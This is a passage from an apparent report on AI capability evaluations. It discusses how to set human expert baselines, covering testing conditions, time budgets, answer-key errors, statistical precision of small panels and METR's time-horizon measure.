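To rule out a dangerous capability, evaluators have to give the model everything a plausible attacker could give it. A determined attacker will try other prompts if the first one fails, and will use web search even if the human experts in the evaluation had none. The right conditions for the human participants depend on whom they represent. If they represent the adviser a novice cannot find, they should have the time and tools such an adviser would normally use. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest that time limits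 should often resemble the conditions a real attacker would face.

Unequal conditions don't weaken a conclusion when they work against it. For example, Astra outscored the virologists on VCT even though they answered questions in their own fields and its refusals counted as wrong answers. Better elicitation could only have widened that lead. Similarly, a model that scores below rushed experts under its best conditions would do even worse against experts with enough time. Results are suspect when the inequality helps to produce them, as when a restricted model narrowly loses to well-equipped experts.

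### RE-Bench and the effect of the time budget

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering. Most include a scoring function that people and agents can use to check their current solution. *Technical Performance*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts with a budget of two hours, but the people scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

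Using the same agents and problems, an evaluator could have reported that AI was far ahead of experts at this work after testing only the short time budget, or half as good as them after testing only the long one. The longer budget is more relevant to the danger RE-Bench is meant to track, the automation of AI research, because real research projects take weeks or months.

METR limited each person to eight hours, so the human result for a 32-hour budget combines several attempts and does not show what one expert could do in four working days. METR also let participants use AI tools, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warns may have biased their scores upwards.

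*PaperBench* found a similar crossover the following year. Its eight participants had doctorates in machine learning or were studying for them, and each worked part-time for up to four weeks on papers they felt confident about. The researchers ran o1 for 36 hours. It led at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and were ahead after 24 hours. Part of their lead may come from the scoring, since the researchers used the best of three people's scores but averaged three runs of the model.

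Models have improved a great deal since then. In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still showed room for improvement on RE-Bench. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the Gemini 2.5 models, but its overall score was substantially below the level Google treats as an early warning. By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had stopped running its own automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

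Agents also seem to be getting better at using long time budgets. Tripling o1's time limit from 12 to 36 hours raised its *PaperBench* score only from 24.4% to 26.0%, whereas quadrupling kimi-k3's time on *AutoDataBench* almost tripled its score. The two tests are very different, and three hours is still a short budget. But evaluators can no longer assume that a short test favors the model, because it may now miss much of what the model can do.

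### Comparing resources in an RNA design task

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on a task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The person or model is given RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment, and has to work out how sequence relates to score, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new ones to score as high as possible. Better sequence design could help someone enhance a pathogen or create a new toxin, so Anthropic uses the task as an early indicator of danger, though it does not regard a high score as sufficient evidence on its own.

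Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The model also did the task under a second set of conditions that let it learn from earlier attempts.

| | People | Mythos 5.1, standard | Mythos 5.1, learning from earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No more than two to three hours | Two hours of tool use | 24 hours of tool use |
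| Token budget | Not applicable | One million | Two million |
| Earlier work supplied | None | None | Eight graded reports by an older model |
| Sample | 57 people | Eight attempts | Eight attempts |

Outside reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the resources the model had in its standard test, and worried that the test had understated the model's ability. They priced a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at $50, and the time of a researcher in this field at about $150 to $250 an hour. At those prices, two to three hours of a person's work costs $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The reviewers' lower estimate of 2 to 10 times presumably allows for other costs, such as the graphics processor the model used.

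The two budgets were nearly equal in hours, but the model had the advantage in text, because a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, far more than anyone could read in three hours. The people's time limit was also only an instruction. Anthropic calls them "candidates", which suggests that they were applying for jobs and so had a good reason to work longer than the instructions allowed. If some did, the human scores are too high for a three-hour baseline.

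Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of human scores and the best human score, and compared them with the model's average over eight attempts. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both prediction and design, and its prediction average also passed the 90th percentile. One of its eight prediction attempts beat the best human score, so it would have passed the higher threshold on prediction if Anthropic had judged it by its best attempt.

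The finding that Mythos 5.1 matches strong specialists on this task is fairly secure, because any shortage of tokens would have lowered the model's score. It is less clear whether the model can outperform the best of them, since a larger budget might have raised its average. In the 24-hour test, its median and best prediction scores were higher, although results varied more between attempts.

Anthropic did not compare the 24-hour results with the human scores, because the people had no earlier attempts to learn from. Omitting the comparison is correct if the aim is identical conditions. But the longer test is more informative for ruling out danger, because an attacker could supply earlier attempts and wait 24 hours. The task had little influence on Anthropic's overall judgment that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic based that judgment mainly on weaknesses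 that experts found while working with the model.

### When people disagree with the answer key

Good testing conditions cannot correct a wrong answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, recruited 240 people online and gave them questions from ten public AI tests. The questions needed no specialist knowledge, asking, for instance, whether a remark was ironic, whether an action was morally permissible, or what a character in a story believed. Each person answered 30 questions from one test, and the study covered 300 questions in all.

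On average, only 63.51% of participants agreed with the official answer to a question. On 80 of the 300 questions, fewer than half did. One question was about a statement that there was nothing wrong with some quotations or with discussing a woman's art. The official answer was that the statement was unsupportive, but most participants considered it supportive. A model could score 90% on tests like these and appear better than people, when on many questions it had only matched an official answer that most people reject.

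Participants rated each option on a scale from 1 to 100 instead of choosing one answer, as they would have in the original tests. Of these ratings, 57.69% fell between 20 and 80, showing uncertainty that a multiple-choice format would have hidden. However, 63.51% is not a human baseline for the original tests, because people might answer differently if they had to choose.

Ying and colleagues recommend judging whether AI is human-like by comparing its answers with the full range of human answers, including people's mistakes. That makes sense for questions about irony or moral judgment, which may have no single right answer. It would not work for virology, because the reason a cell culture died does not depend on what most virologists think. Even in virology, disagreement among experts can reveal a faulty question.

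Suppose 5 of the 50 answers in the invented virology key are wrong, and the experts know the correct ones. Their baseline is then 10 percentage points too low. A model with the same knowledge loses the same 10 points, so the comparison is still fair. But a model trained on the answer key gets those points, and appears 10 points better than experts with the same knowledge.

In one example of good practice written by McCaslin and colleagues, two further experts check the answer key, and the evaluators discard any question on which the experts disagree. This removes many errors, but it may also remove sound questions that only one expert had the practical experience to answer, and those are some of the most valuable questions on a test of tacit knowledge.

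## How precisely a small group can set the mark

In an earlier example, ten experts scored between 12% and 45% and averaged 25.2%, while the model scored 30%. Ten other experts with the same qualifications would have had a different average, perhaps one above 30%. Before drawing any conclusion from the 4.8-point gap, evaluators need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### Four sources of random error

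| What varies by chance | What reduces the error |
|---|---|
| Which people take the test | More people |
| Which questions are on the test | More questions, or comparing scores question by question |
| The model's answers from one run to the next | More runs |
| The graders' marks | More graders and clearer marking rules |

Reducing one source of uncertainty does little to reduce the others. Running the model a thousand times makes its score very precise, but a baseline from ten people remains as uncertain as before.

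The choice of questions is a source of error only if the conclusion goes beyond those questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency in 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ reliably on the first measure but not on the second. Safety conclusions nearly always concern the second, because an attacker's failed experiment is unlikely to be one of the 100 on the test.

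Variation between runs is the easiest error to reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that this variation usually contributed more error than the choice of questions. However, extra runs can't remove all of the error. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), where questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, averaging four runs halves the variance (the square of the standard error, explained below), but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it.

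People can't take a test repeatedly in this way because, as Wang points out, they can't completely forget their previous thoughts. Evaluators therefore have trouble telling whether an expert had a bad day or lacked the knowledge.

### The error of the gap

A standard error is roughly the typical distance between a measured average and the average that evaluators would get from an unlimited supply of similar people or questions. For a mean score, it is the standard deviation *s* of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number:

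SE = *s* / √*n*

The ten experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10.3 points, so the standard error of their mean is 10.3 / √10, or 3.3 points. The 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, rather than the 1.96 used for large samples, because the standard deviation is uncertain with only ten people. The interval therefore runs from about 18 to 33%, which includes the model's 30%.

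The model's score is a proportion *p* of *n* questions, and its standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 30% on 100 questions, that is 4.6 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(3.3² + 4.6²) ≈ 5.6 points

The 95% interval for the 4.8-point gap runs from about −6 to +16, so the evaluators can't distinguish the gap from zero. They also can't conclude that the model and the experts are equally good, because the same data are compatible with a model 16 points better than the average expert. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't justify treating the capability as ruled out.

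These formulas are unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the observed results thousands of times, were also too narrow. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper that introduced TroubleshootingBench, uses bootstrap intervals for model scores.

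The standard formula fails most badly when a model gets every question wrong. If a model answers none of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though evaluators were certain the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 16%.

### Comparing question by question

The calculation of the gap assumed independent errors, but the experts and the model took the same test. An unusually easy set of questions would raise both scores and leave much of the gap unchanged. Evaluators can remove this shared error by subtracting one score from the other on each question and then averaging the differences. The variance of each difference is

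Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is large when both sides find the same questions hard.

Suppose model A gets 30 of 100 questions right and model B gets 25. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 6.3 points for the gap. Comparing the models question by question can reduce that error, depending on how much their correct answers overlap. If A got every question right that B did, they disagree on only five questions and the standard error falls to 2.2 points. If A alone was right on 20 questions and B alone on 15, the standard error is 5.9 points, only slightly below 6.3.

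Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be statistically significant when evaluators compare only overall scores. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A very small test remains imprecise even with perfect agreement about difficulty. If two models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, so all five disagreements would favour the same model one time in 16. That is too often for the usual 5% standard, so *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) puts the smallest gap that an exact test can detect at six questions. A and B's five-point gap is too small, although the standard error of 2.2 made it look significant. On a 48-question version of the coding test SWE-bench,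 six questions are 12.5 points. Real models also disagree in both directions, so a true gap would have to be about 20.7 points for evaluators to detect it 80% of the time.

To compare a model with a panel, evaluators can take the model's score on each question and subtract the share of experts who answered it correctly. This removes the effect of question difficulty that the model and the experts share, but not the error from having only ten experts. A longer test would help a little, because some of the spread in the experts' scores reflects luck on these particular questions, but even an infinitely long test would reduce the standard error of their mean only from 3.3 points to about 3.0.

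### Percentiles and best scores

OpenAI sets several of its cut-offs at the experts' 80th percentile, which is harder to estimate than the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of the 80th percentile is about 1.4 times that of the mean, or 4.7 points for the invented panel. The best of ten scores has an even larger standard error, about 6 points.

A simpler calculation doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. Each expert has an 80% chance of scoring below the profession's true 80th percentile, so the chance that all ten do, making even the panel's best score too low, is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 11%. The range of the ten scores, from 12 to 45%, would contain the true 80th percentile only 89% of the time, so calculating a 95% interval for it requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The chance that everyone falls below the true 80th percentile is 7% for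 a panel of 12 and less than 0.1% for a panel of 36.

On TroubleshootingBench, 12 scientists set the mark of 36.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%. If the 156 questions were independent, the standard error of Astra's score would be 4.0 points. But each of the 52 protocols has three questions, and a model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three wrong. Miller found that allowing for such clusters can triple the standard error on real tests. In the worst case, Astra's three answers on each protocol are either all right or all wrong, so its results amount to 52 independent answers and the standard error is 6.9 points.

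If the 12 scientists' scores were as spread out as those of the invented panel, the mark would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. Astra's lead of 12 points would then be between 1.5 and 2.1 standard errors, which suggests that Astra is above the mark but doesn't establish it. On VCT, which has 322 questions and 36 virologists, its lead of 25 points would be more than six standard errors under the same assumptions. The evidence that Astra is above the expert mark therefore comes mainly from VCT.

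### Close to a cut-off

Suppose evaluators set a rule-out cut-off at 50% on a test of 50 questions, and a model's true success rate is 45%. The model will still get at least 25 right about 29% of the time. A model with a true rate of 55% will score below the cut-off about 20% of the time, which would falsely reassure the evaluators.

| Questions | True rate 45%, scores 50% or more | True rate 55%, scores below 50% |
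|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 20% |
| 200 | 9% | 7% |
| 500 | 1% | 1% |

Evaluators who worry most about false reassurance can require a margin. To have less than a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is exactly 50%, they should rule out the capability only if the model answers 18 or fewer of the 50 questions correctly (36%). But this rule would also fail to clear a model with a true rate of 40% about two-thirds of the time. Changing the cutoff reduces one of these errors but increases the other, whereas a longer test reduces both.

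These figures treat the 50% as exact. When the cut-off comes from a small panel, its own error adds to the model's.

### Disagreement between graders

Marking against a fixed list of correct options, as VCT does, involves no judgement. Free-text answers need graders, who may disagree. The percentage of answers on which they agree can be misleading, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

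κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 90% of answers and each passes half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If they still agree on 90% but each passes 94%, chance agreement is about 89% and kappa is only 0.1. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to report a statistic of this kind and, when a model does the grading, whether anyone checked its marks against those of human experts or another automated grader.

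Such imbalances occur in practice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines AI graders on the safety test AILuminate, where 94% of ratings were "safe" and disagreement was concentrated in the borderline cases. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and graders' differing reactions to particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. In two applications, standard errors that ignored choices such as the grader and the wording of its instructions were 53 to 70% too small, so the real errors were two to three times as large as they appeared.

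Adding questions doesn't always solve this problem. A grader who is equally harsh on everyone lowers both scores and barely changes the gap between them, but one who prefers one side's style biases the gap on every question. Only more graders or better marking rules will reduce that error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this effect among AI graders. On the conversation test MT-Bench, a single grader giving scores from 0 to 5 could not reach the conventional standard of reliability with any number of questions. Asking the grader which of two answers was better nearly removed the problem, but introduced a bias toward the answer shown first, which won 8.6 percentage points more often.

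The same thing could happen when graders compare experts with a model. An AI grader might score a model's long, orderly explanation higher than a virologist's two-line note with the same diagnosis. That would lower the human baseline and could cause a false alarm. Hiding who wrote each answer would not fully prevent this, since the style would remain.

### How many people and questions are enough

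Evaluators can calculate before a test how large a gap it is likely to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, the real gap must be at least about 2.8 standard errors to reach that power, the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for power. Detecting a ten-point gap therefore requires a standard error of no more than 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6 points.

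With the invented panel's standard deviation and a model scoring about 30%, the condition is

10.3² / people + 2,100 / questions ≤ 12.7

where 2,100 is 30 × 70, the variance of the model's result on a single question, and 12.7 is the square of the largest acceptable standard error before rounding.

| People | Questions needed to detect a ten-point gap |
|---|---|
| 8 | No number is enough |
| 10 | About 1,020 |
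| 12 | About 550 |
| 20 | About 285 |
| 36 | About 215 |
| Unlimited | About 165 |

The original design, with ten people and 100 questions, has only about a 43% chance of detecting a ten-point gap and would need a gap of about 16 points to reach 80% power. The table's figures for the smallest panels are slightly optimistic because they use the large-sample multiplier. Comparing scores question by question and averaging several runs would usually reduce the number of questions needed, but not the minimum number of people.

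Ten more experts can take the place of more than 700 questions here, and may cost less than writing them. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) paid biologists $200 per task in *ABC-Bench*, with a five-hour limit. At that rate, ten more people would cost $2,000 per task. Finding them is probably harder than paying them, especially in a field with few specialists.

Not every test needs this much precision. On ABC-Bench's task of programming a laboratory robot, nine experts averaged 20%, while two models had perfect scores in all ten runs, so doubling the panel would not change the conclusion. A panel should be large enough to detect the smallest gap that would change a safety decision, and McCaslin and colleagues say that evaluators should ideally choose its size by calculation.

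It is also easier to show that a model is below a fixed cut-off than to show that it differs from a human baseline, because the baseline is itself uncertain. Safety comparisons between two models have the same difficulty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that eight sets of safety prompts have 15 to 59% power to detect a halving of a 1% rate of unsafe answers, and that reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Yet several of the same sets are large enough to put a useful upper limit on one model's rate.

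Small studies also tend to exaggerate gaps if researchers publish only the significant results. With ten experts and 100 questions, a gap has to be about 11 points to be significant, so a true gap of five points would be published only if a study measured it as about 11 or more. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found a slight tendency for smaller studies to report larger effects in experiments where people rated computer-generated text.

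### What published tests report

Most published tests have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers on language-model benchmarks, found that 146 papers compared models with people and 305 did not. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the same review found that only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anand audited 628 papers and found that 46–67% reported some kind of uncertainty, depending on who coded the papers. Fewer than a quarter said whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

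Surveys of related research suggest that small groups are normal. In *SPHERE* (2025), only five of 39 studies of people using AI systems had more than 30 participants. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) found a median of three human graders per study, and *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that language-technology papers from 2023 to 2025 often left out important details of how people did the grading. None of these figures counts baseliners. The biology results described so far relied on groups of 9 to 57 baseliners.

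Even a report that gives an error figure can leave readers unsure how precise the baseline is. Liu and colleagues give the average score of 12 experts on a DNA design task as 0.33 ± 0.12. If 0.12 is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.59. If it is the standard deviation of the experts' scores, the interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.41. Their chart shows an interval around each model's score but none around the human mean, which is drawn as a dashed line.

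Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with an expert reference of 33% on SecureBio's 200-question Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. SecureBio says that a score of 33% exceeds the median expert's. Beam scored 48.5% over three runs, with a standard error of at most 3.5 points, so it is clearly above 33%. How confidently we can say that it beats the typical biologist depends on how many experts took the test and how much their scores varied. The report also ranks Beam eighth of 13 models, but five of the models above it scored between 51.8% and 52.3%, a range equivalent to one question.

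## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

Most human baselines are scores on one particular test. METR's time horizon instead measures each task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so evaluators can add longer tasks when models saturate the old ones and still use the same scale.

### From timed attempts to a horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest nearly 30 hours. To time the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task, and an automatic scorer checks whether each one succeeded.

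METR keeps only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* times. If two people succeed, one in 2 hours and the other in 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the arithmetic mean is 5. One very slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than it raises the arithmetic mean.

The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

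*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% horizon, set *p* to 0.8, which makes (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup> equal to 1/4:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>

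For a model with *h* = 4 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 4 × 0.099 hours, or about 24 minutes. If β were 0.8, it would be about 42 minutes. The 50% horizon is more relevant for an attacker who can retry easily and can see when an attempt has worked. A company that wants to give a model work it can't easily check needs far higher reliability, perhaps 98% or more.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on any particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would therefore have helped it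 mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

### Judgement calls in the human times

If two more people tried the task above and gave up after 10 and 12 hours, METR would still record 4 hours. If they had instead finished at those times, the geometric mean of all four times would be 6.6 hours. The true figure is presumably higher, since neither had finished. Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author of the original paper, explained in January 2026 that contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons. That justifies leaving out someone who misread the instructions, but not someone who worked for 12 hours and was stuck. Leaving out people who got stuck makes the task look shorter and the model look weaker, which makes false reassurance more likely.

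Most of the other choices about people have the opposite effect. METR's contractors are skilled, but Kwa expects that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If the concern is that a model could automate an AI company's own research, those engineers are the natural comparison, and times from slower people exaggerate the model's horizon. Times from poorly motivated contractors would exaggerate it too.

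Contractors also lack context, so a repair that takes the software's maintainer an hour might take them all day. METR acknowledges that its times probably overestimate how long experts need, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less than a day of an established employee's work.

Some tasks have no usable human times because nobody tried them or too few people succeeded. A researcher then estimates the time, sometimes after asking an expert. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29%. The share is much higher among long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

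Alexander Barry of METR compared guesses of how long tasks take with measured times, using tasks that had both. About 80% of the guesses fell within a factor of four of the true length, so a task guessed to take 12 hours could easily take 3. A single timed attempt is only a little better, with 80% falling within a factor of about three. Timing people helps mainly when several attempts are averaged. Based on Barry's estimate of the spread, averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor to about 1.6. Barry could check guesses only on tasks that somebody had completed, and guesses about tasks nobody completed may be worse.

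These errors don't simply cancel, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose times are too high. A model that solves an eight-hour task recorded as 20 hours gets credit for 20 hours.

### Judgement calls in the curve

Until March 3, 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a mistake. It subtracted a penalty that grew with β², a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to keep estimates away from extreme values. The penalty made every curve too shallow. Strong models succeed on most of the suite, and a shallower curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake lengthened the strongest models' horizons.

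Even without the penalty, the logistic curve can behave oddly. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. When Barry altered its results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. A steep logistic curve gives failure on a trivial task almost no probability, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower and push the 50% point towards longer tasks.

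A few tasks can affect a horizon estimate as much as the shape of the curve does. When Barry left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. It fell mainly because Opus 4.6 had scored highly on RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

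ErnestScribbler (2026) measured the effect of several choices about human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong. The table combines those results with Barry's results and Kwa's estimate of the effect of the type of mean.

| Change | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% longer |
| Use the arithmetic mean | About 25% longer |
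| Assume that all human times are wrong by the typical spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Correct the regularisation mistake | Up to 20% shorter for recent models |
| Fit another reasonable curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Cap all task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models |
| Correct for random error in task lengths | Perhaps 30% shorter for the strongest models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

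Most of these effects are smaller than the uncertainty METR already reports. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. If evaluators had set a rule-out cut-off at 40 hours, one working week, they could not have confidently placed this model below it, although its central estimate was less than a third of that. The interval mainly reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the suite, which Barry considers the largest source. It is calculated as if the human times were exact. ErnestScribbler found that including their random error widens the intervals by 14%, but even the wider intervals don't account for an error that all the human times share.

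### First-solve times from hacking contests

Cybersecurity evaluators can get human times from capture-the-flag contests without hiring anyone. In these contests, teams race to break into deliberately vulnerable programs, and organisers often record when the first team solved each puzzle. This first-solve time measures the fastest team on that puzzle, whereas METR's figure describes a typical successful contractor.

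Barry's estimate of the spread between individual attempts gives a rough idea of the difference. If a hundred teams attempt a puzzle that typically takes seven hours, and their times vary as much as those of METR's contractors, the fastest team should need about one hour. With only ten teams, the fastest should need about two. The fastest time therefore depends on how many teams compete as well as on how hard the puzzle is. Similarly, the best score in a panel of experts depends on the size of the panel.

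A model that solved half of such puzzles would have a horizon of one hour measured by first-solve time and seven hours by METR's measure. Evaluators who compared the one-hour figure with a cut-off based on how long ordinary professionals take would be falsely reassured.

First-solve times come from contestants who badly want to win, which is an advantage. But several members of a team may work on a puzzle at once, so an hour on the clock can represent five hours of labour. In many contests the clock also starts when the puzzle is released, not when a team begins work on it, so puzzles that teams leave until last have longer times. Puzzles that nobody solved have no time. The records are useful for ranking puzzles by difficulty, but they don't measure working hours.

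### Why the doubling time is sturdier than the horizon

METR's best-known finding comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which reported in 2025 that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. Later estimates based mainly on recent models put the doubling time closer to four months.

Some timing errors cannot affect this trend. If every recorded time is *a* times the true one, then the fitted horizon is also *a* times the true one, because the curve depends only on the ratio *t*/*h*. Let the true horizon start at *h*<sub>0</sub> and double every *D* months. After *m* months the measured horizon is

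*h*′ = *a* × *h*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*m*/*D*</sup>

which still doubles every *D* months. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as the right comparison group would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be and the doubling time would be correct.

An error that grows with the length of the task is different. Let the recorded time be *t*′ = *a* × *t*<sup>γ</sup>. The curve keeps its logistic form, with β/γ in place of β, and the measured horizon becomes

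*h*′ = *a* × *h*<sub>0</sub><sup>γ</sup> × 2<sup>γ*m*/*D*</sup>

This doubles every *D*/γ months. If γ is 1.2, meaning recorded times exaggerate long tasks more than short ones, a true doubling time of six months looks like five. If γ is below 1, progress looks slower than it is.

Kwa argues that even errors of this second kind matter little, because METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. This holds if the error builds up evenly. An error that grew steadily to threefold across that range would give a γ of about 1.12 and shorten the measured doubling time by 11%. But the guessed times are concentrated among the long tasks. If the threefold error built up entirely between one-hour and ten-hour tasks, γ would be about 1.48 there, and a true doubling time of six months would be measured as about four. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the concern that errors of this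 kind could have misled METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025, though nobody has shown that they did.

ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which suggests that random errors, dropped failures and uniformly slow contractors have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger contractors. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, γ would be below 1, and models would be improving faster than the chart shows.

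Errors in the measured horizon matter more for a safety cut-off, which depends on the horizon itself. With a 2.3-fold error, a model measured at 4 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 1.7 to 9.2 hours, so it could be below or above an eight-hour cut-off. However, if horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 is only about five months of progress. A developer could allow for the error by acting five months early, which would be similar to the safety buffer that Google DeepMind describes.

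Even a well-measured past trend also does not establish how growth will continue. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four growth models to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts differed sharply.

### Whether a doubling always means the same thing

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on results from 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which could bend to fit the data but never fall. They also gave each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of equal length could differ.

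Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite was not much harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The new curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures, though for most individual models the advantage was within the noise. It changed the horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range most, moving some outside METR's published intervals, and hardly affected the strongest models.

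Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore rank models well and track their progress, while the minutes on its axis are wrong in places. Such errors are a minor problem for a trend but a larger one for a cut-off in hours. Today's models are far beyond the flat stretch, but there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among longer tasks, and METR's straight-line fit could not reveal it.

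Gregory Lewis argues more broadly in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that measures of AI capability lack units of constant size. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but capability scores have no equivalent, so a chart can't show whether one model's advance was bigger than another's. This is a good reason to distrust claims that AI progress is exponential in some deep sense. It matters less for safety thresholds, because evaluators only need to know which side of the threshold a model is on.

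### Comparing success rates as well as times

METR drops failed human attempts, so its time horizon doesn't show whether people are more reliable than the model. A model that succeeds on half of all four-hour tasks would be more reliable than the contractors if only 30% of them could finish such tasks.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* includes the failed human attempts. It fits one logistic curve to the model's success rates and another to the human success rates, and defines the horizon as the task length at which the two cross. On shorter tasks, the model is at least as reliable as people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. On that trend, models would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

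The question is a good one, but the data can't answer it precisely. If *h*<sub>m</sub> and β<sub>m</sub> describe the model's curve and *h*<sub>p</sub> and β<sub>p</sub> the people's, the curves cross at a length *t* given by

log *t* = (β<sub>m</sub> log *h*<sub>m</sub> − β<sub>p</sub> log *h*<sub>p</sub>) / (β<sub>m</sub> − β<sub>p</sub>)

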